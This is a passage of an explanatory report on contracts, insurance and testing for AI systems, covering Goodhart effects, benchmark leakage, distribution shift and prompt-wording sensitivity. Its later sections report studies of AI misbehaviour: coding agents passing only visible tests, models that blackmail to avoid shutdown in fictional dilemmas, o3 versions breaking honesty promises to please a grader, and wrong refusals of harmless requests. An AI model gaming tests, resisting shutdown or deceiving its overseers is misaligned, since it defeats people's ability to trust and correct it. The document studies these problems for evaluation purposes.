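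OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a more expensive service with guaranteed uptime of 99.9%, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. OpenAI guarantees speed only for GPT-5.6 and older models. According to the *Fast mode FAQ*, some enterprise customers may receive credits if OpenAI misses a speed target.

Anthropic promises less, offering "best-effort availability" for ordinary requests, according to its *Service tiers*. A premium tier targets 99.5% uptime, but Anthropic no longer sells it, and existing holders cannot use it with many of the newest models. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Claude was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April, with roughly 20 hours of disruption. A 99.5% target would have allowed about 11 hours.

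Under the providers' terms, customers bear the risk that outputs are wrong. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide outputs "as is" and expressly decline to promise that they are accurate. Customers must judge whether the outputs suit their purpose and warn their own users to check factual claims independently. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement likewise made customers solely responsible for evaluating accuracy. Both companies generally limit what they owe a customer to the fees from the previous 12 months.

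OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and bar users of ChatGPT for Healthcare from analysing medical images with it. A hospital that wants a guarantee about missed melanomas therefore has to get it from a specialist vendor.

Providers have a reasonable excuse for not guaranteeing accuracy. They sell one model for thousands of uses, and an error rate means little until someone has specified the task and the correct answers. Google's handbook treats correctness as important but usually outside the reliability engineers' responsibility, because it often depends more on the data in a system than on the infrastructure. That division makes sense for a database, where the customer supplied the data, but less sense for a model, whose answers are what the customer is paying for.

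Jouneaux and Cabot (2025), in *AgentSLA*, found no formal language for writing service-level agreements for AI agents and no settled list of the qualities such agreements should cover. They propose both. Their list includes accuracy, fairness and sustainability, though they know of no precise metric for some other qualities, such as creativity. In their format, each guarantee specifies an agent, the conditions under which the promise applies, and a metric with a threshold. Their worked example is still a promise about speed, requiring the agent to start replying within one second, on average, over the last ten messages.

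Their format also includes a measure of drift, which compares the average over the latest window with the previous window's average. A buyer would need a fixed minimum as well, because a limit on drift alone would be a weak promise. If the agreement allowed accuracy to drop by up to one percentage point between weeks, accuracy could fall by half a point a week for 20 weeks, ten points in all, without a breach.

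### Contracts that put a price on correctness

A supplier can charge by outcome, earning a fee only when the system succeeds. If its AI answers questions from the buyer's customers, for example, the supplier might charge $1 for each question the AI settles without human help. The supplier and buyer then have to agree on what "settled" means, since a customer who stops writing may have got an answer or given up.

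For the melanoma model, a fee of $50 per melanoma found would reward a vendor for flagging every photograph. The hospital could deduct $1 for each false alarm. If a photograph has probability p of showing a melanoma, flagging it then earns the vendor money on average when

50p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. With a deduction of $5, the cutoff rises to about 9%, and the model would miss more melanomas. The two prices therefore set the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as a pair of limits would.

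Under a performance warranty, the customer pays the ordinary fee and the vendor owes a penalty if the model falls below a stated level. Small vendors may not be able to afford the penalty, so some buy insurance against it. This arrangement is called an insurance-backed performance guarantee in slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023). Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, launched this kind of insurance at the end of 2018. Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, reports that it had few buyers at first. Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, describes a newer version with a limit of €15 million. According to The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, it pays when a system misses an accuracy target that the provider and its customer agreed in advance.

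Such cover matters more as ordinary insurance policies increasingly exclude AI risks. Many older policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded these risks. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers are now doing one or the other, more often excluding them.

According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company looks for problems in how the vendor built and monitors a model, such as unrepresentative training data, and then uses past results to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. Better and more stable models get lower premiums. In PLUS's *Demystifying AI Episode 2 Transcript* (2024), the underwriter Alexandra Matthews says she also considers whether the policyholder can measure outside influences on the model or exclude them from the cover.

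Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a vendor that guarantees to catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. Suppose a bank has 1,000 frauds a year and the vendor's model catches 99.2% of frauds in the long run. The vendor would break the 99% guarantee by chance in about 18% of years, but would break a 98.5% guarantee in fewer than 1%. A vendor therefore has good reason to guarantee less than it expects to deliver. Google's handbook similarly recommends setting a stricter internal target than the published one.

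The contract also has to define which losses it covers. If each fraud costs the bank $500 and a 99% guarantee allows ten misses, a model that misses 15 might entitle the bank to $2,500 for the five extra frauds or $7,500 for all 15, depending on the wording. If the model misses exactly ten, the bank loses $5,000 and receives nothing.

A threshold can also be based on human performance. In an example from Munich Re, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the insurer pays if the model makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". This matches what the bank wants, but competent valuers disagree about prices, so the policy would need a rule such as "more than 15% above the average of three independent valuations" before anyone could show that the bank had a claim.

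Vendors that build on another company's language model also face the risk that the company will change it. Munich Re proposes that insurers could respond to an expected or detected decline in performance by changing the fee, lowering the guaranteed threshold, or pausing the guarantee. An insurer can't sensibly price a guarantee on a model that changes without warning. But these terms could leave customers without protection when the model gets worse, so customers should check whether a pause affects errors the model has already made.

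### Showing that a model missed too much

Suppose a vendor promises to flag at least 95% of melanomas each quarter, with a refund if it fails. If the hospital sees 40 melanomas a quarter, the error budget is two misses. A model that misses exactly 5% in the long run would still exceed this budget in about 32% of quarters, while a model that misses 10%, twice the limit, would stay within it in about 22%. Counting over a year would raise the budget to eight misses in 160 melanomas, and the worse model would stay within that only about 2% of the time. This test would be fairer, but the hospital might use a bad model for a year before a refund was due.

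These figures assume that someone finds every missed melanoma. Server logs record an outage automatically, but patients the model clears usually don't get a biopsy. Suppose the model misses four of the 40 melanomas, and only one of those four patients has been diagnosed when the hospital does its count. The hospital then knows of 37 melanomas, one of which the model missed. It records a miss rate of 2.7% instead of the true 10%, so the vendor keeps its full fee.

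The hospital could look for the others by re-examining a sample of the patients the model cleared. If it took 2,000 photographs, one per patient, and the model wrongly flagged a fifth of the harmless lesions, the model would have cleared 1,572 people. A dermatologist who re-examined 200 of them at random would have about a 58% chance of finding none of the four melanomas the model missed. It would be cheaper to wait a year or two, compare the hospital's list with a cancer registry, and then settle the refund. Either way, the contract should specify who gathers the evidence and who pays for it.

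### Who receives the money

A refund gives the vendor a reason to count its misses and reduce them, but a small refund is a weak incentive. Suppose a hospital pays the vendor $20,000 a quarter and gets 10% back after a breach. If retraining the model costs $100,000, the vendor could pay the $2,000 refund every quarter for 12 years and still spend less. Fear of losing the customer may influence the vendor more.

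Putting a price on failure can also weaken the sense of obligation to avoid it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Companies may not behave like parents, but a vendor that has budgeted for refunds could come to see missed melanomas as already paid for and feel less obliged to prevent them.

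The refund also goes to the hospital, so a woman whose melanoma the model missed gets nothing from it. If the model misses only two melanomas in a quarter, it is within its error budget and the hospital gets no refund either, although those two patients are as badly off as they would be after a breach.

An injured patient usually can't enforce the contract between the hospital and the software vendor, because she is not a party to it. English law lets outsiders enforce a term meant to benefit them, but the hospital and vendor can exclude that right. She may be able to sue the hospital for negligence or the vendor for a defective product. An EU directive that covers software, and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The directive offers little to a job applicant whom software unfairly rejects,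 because it doesn't cover lost opportunities.

The providers' terms also affect who pays for such claims. Anthropic protects customers against third parties' claims only if they concern intellectual property. The 2025 OpenAI agreement required customers to cover OpenAI's costs if someone sued OpenAI over an application the customer had built. Suppose a clinic paid a provider $60,000 a year and owed an injured patient $1 million. Under a cap of 12 months' fees, the clinic could recover at most $60,000 from the provider. It would first have to show that the provider had broken a promise, and the provider had made none about accuracy.

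Munich Re also insures firms against lawsuits by applicants or patients over an AI system's decisions. This can help the people harmed, because a court award is worth little if the defendant can't pay. But they still have to discover the harm, which is hard for applicants who never learn why they were rejected, and then win their case. The insurer's tests don't settle such cases. Munich Re acknowledges that a firm can lose a discrimination suit even if its model does well on an agreed fairness metric, because courts apply different definitions.

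A contract can use the remedy to help patients instead. The hospital could require the vendor to pay for re-examining everyone the model cleared in any quarter when it broke the limit. At $100 each, 1,572 examinations would cost $157,200, more than the price of retraining the model. The examinations might find the missed melanomas while doctors could still treat them. The vendor would charge more for this promise or insure against it, and the hospital would have to decide whether to pay the higher price for a benefit that goes to its patients.

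## What happens when developers optimise for the measures in the contract?

A vendor that must pay for 1,572 re-examinations whenever its model exceeds the limit has a strong reason to reduce the measured miss rate. It can build a better model, but there may be cheaper ways to lower the measured rate without finding more melanomas.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original remark that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

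Taken literally, Strathern's wording is too strong, because whether a target spoils a measure depends on how people meet it. If a vendor lowers its miss rate by collecting more photographs of rare melanomas, it improves the measure and also gets closer to the goal.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation breaks the statistical link between a goal and the measure that stands for it. They describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

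Regressional Goodhart occurs because every score is partly luck. In the simplest model,

M = G + noise

where M is the score and G is the quality the buyer wants. Choosing the highest M favours high quality, but it also favours good luck. Suppose ten vendors offer models that all miss 6% of melanomas, and the hospital tries each on 100 fresh cases. There is about a 79% chance that the best result will be three misses or fewer, so the hospital will probably expect a much better model than it gets. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form to correct, because a buyer who knows how noisy the test is can discount the winning score.

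The harm from the noise depends on how often the noise is very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect if the noise follows a bell curve. But if extreme errors are common enough, the items with the highest scores can be worse than those just below them. For example, one of 100 candidate models might have had the test photographs in its training data. It would get a perfect score no matter how bad it was, so a hospital that picked the top scorer would pick that model.

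In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure outside the range where people observed its link to the goal. Suppose hospitals have used models with miss rates between 3% and 10%, and lower miss rates went with earlier treatment. A hospital might conclude that a limit of 0.1% would be better still. A vendor could meet that limit most easily by flagging almost everything. If the hospital takes 2,000 photographs a quarter, 40 of them of melanomas, a model that flags a fifth of the harmless lesions would send dermatologists about 430 patients. A model that flags 90% of the harmless lesions would send them about 1,800, and someone with melanoma might then wait months for an appointment.

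Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Suppose the hospital's model sees 100 subtle melanomas a year and misses eight. The hospital then starts photographing obvious melanomas that family doctors used to send straight to a surgeon. If 100 of these arrive and the model flags them all, the miss rate falls from 8% to 4%, which is within the limit, but the model still misses the same eight patients. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Good answers may tend to be longer because they contain more information, but a model that learns to write longer answers may do so without adding information.

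Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story about people in India who bred cobras after British officials offered a reward for dead ones. In the melanoma example, a vendor might learn that the test photographs all come from one clinic and tune its model to that clinic's camera, making it less accurate for patients elsewhere.

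### Effort moves to what the buyer measures

A vendor can also neglect the buyer's goals without misleading anyone. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

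A simplified version of their model shows why the critics might be right. A vendor divides its effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. Its costs depend only on the total, t₁ + t₂, and the hospital pays it

pay = fixed fee + α × (t₁ + measurement error)

An extra hour costs the vendor the same on either task but earns α only on the measured task. If the vendor cares only about money, it will put all its effort into the measured task whenever α is positive. With a fixed fee alone, the vendor has no financial reason to prefer either task and can divide its time as the hospital asks, provided it is willing to do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed fee can be the best contract even when one task has a good, objective measure.

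For the melanoma model, the unmeasured work might include showing nurses how to avoid blurred photographs and investigating dermatologists' complaints. A bonus for each percentage point cut from the miss rate would give the vendor a reason to move engineers off this work. Vendors also want to renew their contracts, so they would probably continue some of it. But the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be.

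Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that it helps to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The hospital could pay the vendor partly by results and have its own salaried staff train the nurses and handle the complaints.

### Trying models until one passes

A developer can also exploit luck by taking a valid test many times. A model that misses 7% of melanomas breaks the hospital's limit, and its chance of passing the 59-melanoma test is only 0.93⁵⁹, or 1.4%. But suppose a vendor has 20 such models and tries each one on 59 fresh melanomas. The chance that at least one passes is

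1 − (1 − 0.93⁵⁹)²⁰ ≈ 24%

With 100 models it is about 75%. The vendor could offer the hospital the model that passed, with an accurate record of its test, and that model would still miss 7% of melanomas. The vendor can easily produce 20 models by training the same network from 20 random starting points, because each starting point gives a slightly different version.

Passing is even easier if the vendor can reuse the same 59 cases. A model that misses 7% will miss about four of them, and a vendor that learns which four can correct those mistakes and pass the next time, even though the model's true miss rate has barely changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a milder version, "adaptive overfitting", in which developers never train on the test cases but repeated results influence their decisions until the model suits the test. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026)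 warns that a large enough search against a fixed test can find changes that raise the score but worsen performance on other tasks.

A well-known case is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted the same model twice without telling the site. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, so a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by chance. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed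 on the site, but anyone could repeat this experiment.

### Diesel engines, air bags and bottle caps

Regulators have dealt with these problems for decades. The US emissions test for heavy truck engines averaged laboratory measurements taken at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. In the 1990s, manufacturers sold engines that met the limit in the laboratory, but after a truck had been on the road for some time, its engine's computer switched to settings that improved fuel economy and increased pollution.

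Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that these trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued the manufacturers in 1998, claiming that they had installed illegal "defeat devices". The manufacturers disputed this but agreed to pay $83 million.

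Volkswagen later did much the same with its cars for nearly seven years. Its software kept emissions within the limit when a car was connected to laboratory equipment, but on the road the cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted level. The company faced a $14.7 billion judgment. Regulators learned of the problem only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road, as Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*.

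Both cases involved a numerical limit and an objective test, and the law expressly banned defeat devices. *The Law of the Test*, Coglianese and Nash's longer history of diesel regulation, argues that letting firms choose how to comply also encourages them to find ways of passing the test that defeat its purpose.

Other standards failed without any deception. The first US performance test for air bags used crash-test dummies the size of an average man. Air bags that passed the test protected many people but killed children and smaller adults in minor crashes, because they inflated with a force suited to a larger body. The standard now requires dummies of several sizes.

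Regulators also required containers for medicines and dangerous household products to be hard for children to open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults struggled to open the new containers and then left them open, which made poisoning more likely. According to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open them. A melanoma contract that limited missed cancers but not false alarms would have a similar gap.

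Coglianese chose these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often performance standards fail. He points out that researchers know surprisingly little about how well such standards work in practice.

### Tuning to public benchmarks

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Something similar can happen with language models. Developers compete on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Copies of the tasks circulate online and can enter the training data, with or without the developer's knowledge.

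*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes this from "benchmaxxing", where a developer tunes a model to the style of a benchmark without training on its test items. To look for such tuning, the paper compares results on 89 programming tasks with results on slightly altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some alterations may have made the tasks harder, so tuning may not explain the whole drop.

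There is stronger evidence that models were trained on test items. The researchers gave four base models (models that have had only the first stage of training) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them continue writing after the answer. Some then reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did so for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a popular programming benchmark, and copied a spelling mistake.

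When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first to last among the four. This adjustment is harsh because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those problems anyway. Two of the other models lost about 1.5 points or less, so a base model can score well without relying much on leaked items.

A test can also overstate quality when nothing has leaked. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 code changes by AI models. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements. Some changes had poor style, while others did not solve the problem or broke other code. METR notes that, unlike human programmers, the models could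 not revise their work after feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when AI agents can see the tests they have to pass. The agents built 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. They could run tests of each feature as often as they liked, but the researchers also scored them on hidden tests that combined the same features. Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared, and it tended to be larger for bigger programs.

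The researchers call this gap "reward hacking", meaning an agent satisfies the test instead of its purpose. Some agents wrote code that worked only for the visible tests. Other failures look more like ordinary bugs, in which each feature works alone but not with the rest. Both kinds of failure would equally mislead a buyer who saw only the visible results.

### Training on the test, and models that please the grader

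Anthropic's researchers had a test that put models in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the rate of misbehaviour on this test by training a model on thousands of similar dilemmas. Examples of a model behaving well reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%.

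But the model did not improve on separate audits that covered other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the test had mainly made it less useful for finding problems. The researchers got the same improvement on the test, and better audit results, from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas.

They consider it sensible to train on cases like those in a test when the problem is narrow. The melanoma model has a narrow task, so if the test photographs are a fair sample of the hospital's patients, the vendor should train on similar photographs, though not the same ones. The danger is greater when a small set of cases stands for something much broader, as when a few fictional dilemmas are used to test for good character.

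A model can also learn to pursue high scores in general. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect adversarial Goodhart effects from the models it studied, because they were too weak to manipulate their measure deliberately. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found signs of it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the two agree, so the researchers made them disagree:

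1. They made two copies of the same version of the model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest, and compared how often each copy broke it.

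With an early version from the training run, the copies broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the model's beliefs about the grader mattered much more by then. The finding concerns unreleased versions of one model, and the trend varied between tasks.

This problem arises for contracts that cover language models and agents, but not for an ordinary image classifier like the melanoma model, which has no beliefs about graders. If a language model or agent behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it, a good test score is weak evidence of how it will behave without a grader. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested.

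### Defences

Private test questions make it harder to train a model on the answers. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, has published 30 of its 142 questions and kept the rest private. Models scored 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the private ones. They therefore had no obvious advantage on the public set, although the benchmark's developers note that this comparison does not rule out leaks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing scores on public and private tests of matching difficulty, and cites a study in which some models scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public version.

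A private test is expensive to build and has to be renewed, because each reported result reveals a little about it. For the hospital, each renewal means collecting thousands more photographs. Vendors can't check a secret test for mistakes, so someone they trust has to do it. Secrecy also doesn't help if the test leaves something out. The same air bags would have passed a secret test that used the same dummies.

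Testers can correct such omissions at renewal. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for strengthening the tests in a widely used programming benchmark by looking for wrong solutions that still pass. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions and changed the ranks of all of the top 30 agents.

Limits on retesting address the selection effect. If the hospital allows 20 attempts, it can divide the 5% chance of a false pass among them, as it would among skin types, giving each attempt 0.25%. To pass, a model must then detect all 117 melanomas in its test, so the hospital needs 2,340 fresh cases for all 20 attempts. Singh and colleagues propose capping how many private versions a company can test at once and permanently publishing every result. Vendors can still practise on their own photographs, which does no harm if the official cases are fresh. But a limit for each vendor doesn't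 prevent the selection effect when many vendors submit one model each.

Using several measures makes it harder to improve one by sacrificing another. For example, a contract can limit both misses and false alarms, and a rule can require containers to be both child-resistant and easy for adults to open. According to Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), another measure is worth adding only if it provides new information about what the supplier did. A second miss rate calculated from the same photographs would add little, but a check of how the model performs with a different camera could add a lot.

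Each extra test, such as a separate one for each skin type, also makes a good model more likely to fail. The problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described remains for any work the measures don't cover.

Measurement in service is harder to prepare for, because the vendor can't choose the patients. Road tests exposed Volkswagen after years of laboratory tests had failed to. The hospital could also mix archived photographs of confirmed melanomas into the daily stream without telling the vendor. Two a week would give 104 cases a year, enough for a test that allows one miss in 93 cases. The hospital would need photographs the vendor had never seen and a way to keep the results out of patients' records.

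The drawback is that patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. The people who supply the data may also have an interest in the result. As a corporate planner in Finland, Holmström visited factories to collect data for an investment-planning model and found that managers wanted to know which numbers would get them the resources they needed. In the melanoma example, the vendor gains if the hospital overlooks a miss, and the hospital gets a refund if it counts a doubtful case as a miss.

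When cheating is hard to detect, the penalty for it has to be large. If cheating saves a vendor $100,000 and the hospital would discover it one time in ten, it takes a penalty of more than $1 million to deter a vendor that cares only about money. But a large penalty for missing a target also gives people more reason to hide that they have missed it. Holmström concludes that strong financial incentives within firms often do more harm than good, and gives the example of Wells Fargo, a US bank where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

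A contract can reduce this problem by penalising concealment more heavily than honest failure. A vendor that reported a rise in its miss rate might owe only the cost of re-examining patients, while one that hid the rise or tuned its model to test cases it recognised would owe far more and lose the contract. The hospital would still need a way to detect the hidden rise or the tuning.

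## What does a passed test say about conditions that were not tested?

A test result applies to the conditions in which the test took place. Suppose the hospital's model misses 3% of melanomas in photographs that clinic staff take, and 20% in photographs that patients take with their phones. If 10% of the melanomas arrive as phone photographs, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.7%

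and the model meets the 5% limit. If the hospital then encourages patients to send in their own photographs and the share rises to half, the miss rate becomes 11.5%. The model has not changed, and it is no worse at either kind of photograph. It breaks the limit as soon as phones supply more than about 12% of the melanomas.

This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in the test and those in use. A hospital that tested both kinds of photograph separately can recalculate the miss rate for any mixture of the two. It can't do so for a new camera that wasn't in the test, so it has to reason from other evidence, as Shen's distinction between estimating and inferring implies.

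Engineers in older fields can often infer from a passed test what will happen in untested conditions, because they have a theory that connects the two. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed, because engineers know how speed affects a crash. Even then the reasoning needs care, since some air bags that passed their test killed children in minor crashes. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a neural network's errors change from one camera to another.

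### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two models with the same design, training data and test score often behave differently under new conditions. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The test score then gives no reason to prefer one of these models, so which one the developer gets depends on an arbitrary detail, such as the random numbers that start the training.

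Underspecified models can each have different faults, whereas misleading training data can give every model the same fault. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious moles. Because the ink helps predict the diagnosis in such photographs, retraining would probably produce the same fault.

D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in their random starting points, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. Fifty copies of an image classifier averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about half a point apart on the standard test and about 11 points apart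 on the pixelated images. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score under stress.

Similar differences appeared in medical models. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test. Two gave similarly reliable risk scores for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. Ten models for classifying skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. For one type, with 798 cases, chance would produce that much variation only about 3% of the time, but for another, chance could easily explain the variation. The researchers describe the skin results as exploratory.

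A retrained melanoma model may therefore get the same score but handle phone photographs quite differently. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for any required behaviour that the ordinary test does not guarantee. The hospital could add a separate limit for phone photographs, and the vendor could train ten models and choose the one that handles them best, often without losing accuracy elsewhere. Certifying that model would require photographs that were not used to choose it. These stress tests can only cover conditions that someone has thought of.

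### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a test of the model on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019.

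Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. A randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was much worse than the developer had reported. When the alert was set to a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Just 183 of the correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics promptly, and these were the patients an alarm was most likely to help.

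Distribution shift is only part of the explanation. IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from a health research institute at the university, quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by using those orders without giving the doctors any new information.

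Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same ranking measure ranged from 47%, which is worse than guessing, to 83% in outside tests of the model. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a follow-up across nine hospitals suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill.

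Epic released a second version in November 2022. It was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as locally trained. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The ranking measure ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the first version on the same visits.

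The hospitals still needed very different cutoffs. To find 60% of sepsis cases, the alert had to go off at a score of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If a contract had fixed the cutoff at 37 everywhere, Michigan would have missed more cases than Emory. Even with these site-specific cutoffs, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

These figures leave out patients who already met the definition of sepsis within an hour of the start of their evaluation, before a blood count was available. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses would reduce the share of cases the model found there from 60% to about 42%. That would judge a prediction model harshly, but a hospital hoping to catch most sepsis would need to know about these patients. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to validate the model on its own patients.

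### Changes of wording

Language models face another kind of shift, because people can phrase the same request in many ways. According to Levy and Perl, a trivial change to a prompt's syntax reverses a leading model's decision to refuse a harmful request 5% to 20% of the time. Their figure comes from Stanovsky and colleagues, whose experiment supports a narrower claim.

Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark and made 20 versions of each, changing details such as capitalization and the wording of the surrounding instructions. They gave these to 11 openly available models, and another language model judged the replies. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% across the versions. Mixtral 8x7B had the largest range, at 20%.

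The 5% and 20% are therefore gaps between the best and worst of 20 versions, not the share of requests on which a model changes its answer. The gap tends to grow as testers try more versions. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and only about a quarter of the pairwise comparisons were statistically significant.

An overall score can also hide changes in how a model responds to individual requests. If rewording the requests makes a model refuse ten that it used to answer and answer ten that it used to refuse, its score stays the same. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) similarly criticizes tests that score each harmless request separately, because they measure how often a model refuses but not whether a paraphrase would change the result.

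Other experiments confirm that wording matters, though not equally for every model. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), six of eight models complied with unsafe requests 2% to 13% less often when testers phrased the requests as questions. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models on harmless requests that they might wrongly refuse. GPT-4o fell from third to ninth when the testers replaced a fixed set of prompts with newly generated ones, while Claude 3.5 wrongly refused about a third of the requests in each set.

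Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on benchmarks, and they want mandatory human oversight and audits of real outputs for high-risk uses. But their own experiment measured the effect of formatting, and a contract could require the same kind of test. The tester could draw the wording at random along with the request, and the contract could limit both the average failure rate and the rate for the worst wording. That would cover the kinds of rewording the tester knows how to generate.

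### Writing down the operating conditions

Drawing test cases at random requires specifying the population they come from. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates why with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. With the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7%. If the contract requires 90% and doesn't specify the ratio, the two testers will disagree about whether the program passes.

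Wiesbrock proposes a method for writing such conditions down, and demonstrates it by modelling the surroundings of driverless trains:

1. List what can vary, such as the weather, the track and the signals, and divide each into classes.
2. Give each class a probability.
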